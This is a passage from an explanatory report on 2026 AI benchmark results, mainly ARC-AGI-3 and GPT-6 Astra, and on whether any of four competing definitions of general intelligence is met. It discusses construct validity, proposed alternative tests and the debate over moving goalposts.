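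People also made mistakes on these tasks, which Kelly and colleagues call elementary. Individual testers answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four testers solved. Someone with that accuracy on all four variants would get a whole family right about 68% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Nobody tested people's consistency, so the exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. The models' failure rates on the exam also overstate how often they fail at easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrong.

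About 73% of the model's wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. That share is approximate because another AI model sorted the errors. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, which resembles how early language models retrieved stored answers. People did best on pictures and worst on logic and symbol manipulation, the reverse of the model's pattern.

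Kelly and colleagues also tested the effect of reducing a model's reasoning effort. When they cut Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A model reversing a string of letters can write out the letters and go over them again, but if it miscounts the mugs in an image, it has nothing in its text to check the count against, so further reasoning builds on the same mistake. This is some of the most direct evidence that test-time compute helps where a model can check itself. Models differ in how much they depend on that compute, however, and Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at low effort as at its highest setting.

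### How far the prediction holds

How easy a check is depends on who makes it. A person can recount the mugs at a glance, while a model that misreads the picture may misread it again when it checks. In Tower of Hanoi, Apple's simulator could check every move, but the models had no access to it. The prediction works better if it refers to checks that the model itself can make and trust, because it then fits the vision results, the Hanoi failures and the first drafts at Epoch.

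Models make progress more easily when their work is easy to check, but they can also make progress without such checks. The best models answer nearly all of the picture questions correctly with no verifier, and GPT-6.2 Astra does so with an average of only about 200 tokens of reasoning. That looks like better perception rather than more searching. In the Riemann proof, Lean could check the steps but not the plan, and the plan was still good. So Pfister and Jud's stronger claim that methods like o3's can't lead to general intelligence doesn't follow.

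It is also hard to tell whether a model does poorly on such work because it lacks checks when it answers or because it lacked them in training. Developers can generate millions of mathematics problems with known answers, but they can't score millions of research articles as easily. A model might therefore write a poor article because it had little useful practice, even if it could get plenty of feedback on the draft.

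One test would keep the task the same and change only the feedback. Epoch's editors could return each draft with comments, as they would to a junior colleague, and let the model revise it two or three times. If the work then met the employee standard, the model had mainly lacked a reliable check on its first attempt. If the work still fell short after an editor had explained what was wrong, better checking would not be enough.

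## Do these scores meet any definition of general intelligence?

On 3 September 2026, two months before Epoch AI reported that no model met its standard for an employee, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested to reporters that AGI had already arrived. He was introducing GPT-6 Astra, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model."

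Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Android Authority notes that he did not declare on OpenAI's behalf that Astra was AGI. The term "AGI" once mattered legally because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### Brockman's reasons and the replies

His main reason was computer use, Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does. He said it fills in forms and works through spreadsheets, often faster than people can (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He gave more detail in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. Until recently, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to use,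 and many programs offered no way to connect. Brockman called a model that can use any screen "almost this universal connector".

In the same interview, he said OpenAI had once expected a single moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but people turned out to have their own definitions. He cares whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he considers it a minor detail whether the system does so by changing its weights or by writing itself notes.

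Computer use greatly increases the number of tasks a model can attempt, which is a kind of generality, but it doesn't show that the model does those tasks well or would learn a new one quickly.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the man whose company built the data centre. Huang had also declared AGI in March, using a very different test. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said it already could, and added that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value (Fortune, 2026).

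Two Australian researchers told Information Age that they doubted Brockman's claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim against. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

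Someone who profits from declaring AGI may still be right. But it helps to choose a definition before looking at the scores.

### Four definitions side by side

ARC Prize, OpenAI, and Pfister and Jud each have their own standard for general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Gary Marcus, and colleagues, proposes a checklist of ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence.

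| Standard | What it requires | Does broad knowledge help? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can | No, and it can hide slow learning |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Yes |
| Pfister and Jud | Efficiently achieving diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge; a matter of degree, with no threshold | No, it counts against the system |
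| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities | Yes, general knowledge is one of the ten |

It is possible to do well by one of these standards and fail the other. A bright ten-year-old can learn almost any skill, and so comes close to ARC Prize's standard, but wouldn't outperform adults at most paid work. A system that developers had trained laboriously for every occupation might meet OpenAI's standard and still learn new skills slowly.

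The 2026 scores are most relevant to ARC Prize's standard, which combines efficiency with breadth. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, explains that ARC Prize's best-known figure came from the run at maximum effort with the provider adapter. In that run, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By that measure, Astra is more efficient than people, but it is far less efficient in energy or money. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain power during one game costs less than a tenth of a cent, while that run cost about $315 per game. The price includes much more than electricity, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

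The games cover only a small part of the breadth of skills a person can acquire. In a statement OpenAI published with the launch, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said Astra had effectively reached human level on the benchmark. In his own post for ARC Prize the same day, he wrote that the foundation was not claiming that Astra was AGI. These statements are compatible because reaching human level on the games doesn't imply reaching it on every skill.

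Applying OpenAI's standard requires evidence about jobs. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The company did publish a computer-use score of 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. This is progress on a skill many jobs require, but the scores don't compare Astra with the people who do those jobs, and a computer-use test can't cover nursing or construction.

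Some evidence on long, open-ended work is discouraging. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to carry out research. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and produced papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback. Reviewers recommended rejecting their papers. Carrying out research is much closer to doing a job than playing a game is, although the experiment doesn't settle what Astra can do.

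Johnson's more basic objection to OpenAI's definition is that wages, regulation and social choices determine which work is economically valuable. The standard can also shift as machines improve. If AI makes translation almost free, translation will account for less of the economy's value, and doing it well will count for less towards AGI.

Under Pfister and Jud's definition, Astra is probably more intelligent than o3 in some respects, because it had to discover the rules and goals of its games. But all the games share one format, and a model trained on much of the internet does badly on the requirement to rely on little knowledge. Since the definition has no threshold, a score could show only that a system was more or less intelligent than another, not that it had become AGI.

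On Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist, ARC-AGI is mainly relevant to on-the-spot reasoning, one of ten abilities that each count for 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero on the checklist for storing new long-term memories, and ARC-AGI's games don't test whether that has changed. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, notes that Astra loses what it learns in a game when the run ends. A person would still remember most of a game several days after learning it.

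### Does the benchmark measure what it is named for?

Psychologists call this construct validity. A construct is an ability, such as fluid intelligence, that examiners can't observe directly and have to infer from test performance. The inference can fail if the test covers too little of the ability or also measures something else. A mathematics exam with only addition problems covers too little mathematics, and one written in difficult English partly measures reading.

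Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on ARC-AGI-3, said that solving the benchmark wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it hadn't as long as the benchmark remained unsolved. He was quoted in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, which came out before Astra.

An invented example shows when this is right. Suppose that 20% of AI systems have the ability a test is supposed to measure, and 95% of those pass. 40% of the systems without the ability also pass, because their developers prepared them on similar tasks. Now suppose a poor test set-up halves every system's chance of passing.

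| Test set-up | Chance that a system that passed has the ability | Chance that a system that failed has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 37% | 2% |
| Poor | 37% | 14% |

Donkers is right if the test is set up well. A system that fails then almost certainly lacks the ability, but one that passes still probably lacks it, because many systems without the ability also pass. If the test is set up poorly, a system that fails is seven times as likely to have the ability as one that fails under a good set-up.

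People have read too much into low ARC-AGI scores more than once. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the benchmark's creators took scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human-like adaptability. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% "scandalous". OpenAI then tripled Sol's score on the public games by turning on two memory settings, so the low score had exaggerated a real weakness. The early language models' scores on the grid puzzles probably did the same.

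High scores can overstate how general a model's intelligence is. Walsh says ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of AGI, and he doubts that any single test could measure the whole. Developers may also have prepared their models for games like those in the test, and they can improve one of a model's abilities without improving the others. Buntz reports that Astra, when it came out, ranked only third on Artificial Analysis' broad index of model ability, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

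Researchers could test ARC-AGI-3's validity by checking what its scores predict. For example, they could give a dozen models some unfamiliar office software and measure how quickly each learns to use it. If ARC-AGI-3 scores predicted the results better than ordinary benchmarks did, that would be good evidence that the games measure the ability to learn. If the scores predicted only how well models play similar games, the benchmark's name would be too broad for what it measures.

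### Pfister and Jud's unfamiliar worlds

In 2025, Pfister and Jud proposed a different test, which would put each system into simulated worlds it knew nothing about in advance. They thought ARC-AGI had become an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. In their view, entrants had tuned their systems to the puzzles instead of making them more intelligent.

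They sketched a test with ten worlds. In one, the system controls a robot on Mars and has to work out how its body functions before it can build a shelter for astronauts. In another, it uses an alien body to produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. A third is a strategy game in which it has to anticipate what human players will do. There might also be a world in which it can't act and has to make predictions, such as how well a new product will sell. No system would enter the same world twice, and its score would depend on how fully and efficiently it achieved its goals. The organisers could also count training time and limit the system's size.

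ARC-AGI-3, released about a year later, has some of these features. The player has to discover how the world works, and wasted moves lower the score, which addresses Pfister and Jud's complaint about unlimited trials without penalty. It is harder than their test in one respect, because the player must also work out the goal, which Pfister and Jud would tell the system. But its worlds are much less varied than theirs. Every game uses the same kind of grid and a handful of actions, the rules are deterministic, and there are no human opponents.

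The two tests differ most in how much they rely on what people know and can do. ARC Prize assumes core knowledge and keeps only games that people have solved. Pfister and Jud consider this a mistake, because it encourages developers to build in human assumptions. Their test would discourage this, because a system that took ordinary cause and effect for granted would be at a disadvantage in a world where causality worked differently.

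But nobody would know how a score on this test compared with human performance. If a system produced 3% of the required element on the gas planet, that might be a poor result or close to the best anyone could do. The test could still rank systems, but it couldn't show that one had reached human level, which most definitions of AGI require. Someone would also have to choose the worlds, and the No Free Lunch theorems imply that a system's performance depends on the regularities those worlds share. Pfister and Jud concede that enough training could bring limited success without intelligence.

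A compromise would be to use worlds with strange physics that people can still learn, such as one where heavy objects rise and colour determines weight. People's scores could then serve as a baseline, and a system that relied too much on familiar assumptions would do badly.

### Have the goalposts moved?

Pfister and Jud note that people once expected chess, Go and translation to require intelligence, then decided they didn't as soon as programs mastered them. The ARC-AGI series can look like another example of this, since ARC Prize has introduced a harder benchmark each time models got good at the last one. Models have also taken less time to get good at each new version.

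| Benchmark | Released | A leading model had passed 85% by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | July 2026 | 16 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, with the provider adapter | Under six months |

The last of these surprised even Chollet. A Hacker News commenter quotes him as saying he had expected a leading model to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it.

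ARC Prize did not change what passing its benchmark meant after a model passed. When Chollet announced o3's score in December 2024, he wrote in ARC Prize's post that passing was not the same as achieving AGI. He added that ARC-AGI-2 had been in the works since 2022 and that work on a third version had begun. He predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the second version, while a smart person would score over 95%. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), the foundation plans yearly releases up to a fifth version. It is fairer to criticize the benchmark's name, because the first set was originally called just the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and adding "AGI" invites people to treat a high score as the arrival of AGI.

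Chollet wrote in the 2024 post that AGI will be here when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". Replacing a solved benchmark is legitimate under this criterion because each new version is another attempt to find such tasks. If people solve the new tasks and models fail them under fair conditions, the gap between people and AI still exists, however many earlier tests the models have passed.

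Under the criterion, one good set of tasks is enough to refute a claim that AGI has arrived. The claim that AGI has *not* arrived is much harder to refute, because if designers find no suitable tasks this year, a sceptic can always say that they will find some next year. A sceptic who keeps saying this makes the claim unfalsifiable.

Agreeing on the terms of a test before anyone sees the results would fix this, and the exact terms matter less than the agreement. For example, a team of designers might get six months to produce 50 tasks that at least nine in ten adults can solve within ten minutes but a particular model can't solve with its memory switched on. If they failed, sceptics would have to accept that the model had met Chollet's standard.

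Forrester accuses critics of a different shift, redefining AGI until it means superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who helped develop the ten-ability checklist but then based his argument on ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks go far beyond AGI. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, had already defended a demanding standard before Astra came out. It argues that real-world flexibility has always been central to the idea of AGI, and that its supporters confuse this with high benchmark scores. This answers the charge that critics invented a new requirement, but not the charge that they raised the level required.

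Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. In August 2025, Forrester defined AGI as acting autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It now says AGI has arrived but is "barely competent". The first stage of its scheme, which Astra meets, requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires autonomy across domains. Brockman's case for an AGI era, which rests largely on computer use, also falls short of what his company's charter would require.

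ARC-AGI-4 will show whether ARC Prize keeps to Chollet's criterion. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and that it is aimed at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Ordinary people invent things in a small way, as when a child makes up a game with the toys at hand, and tasks of that kind would continue the search for things that ordinary people can do and models can't. But if the tasks require ideas that few people ever have, a model's failure will show only that it falls short of exceptional people.

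Such a benchmark will also be harder to score. A grid is either right or wrong, and a game records when a level is finished, but someone has to judge whether an idea is new and good. Novelty is hard to judge under Chollet's theory, which treats adapting to something new as combining known parts in a new way. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did that. If ARC-AGI-4 is to measure an ability that such a proof doesn't demonstrate, its designers will need to say beforehand what makes an idea more than a new combination of old ones.
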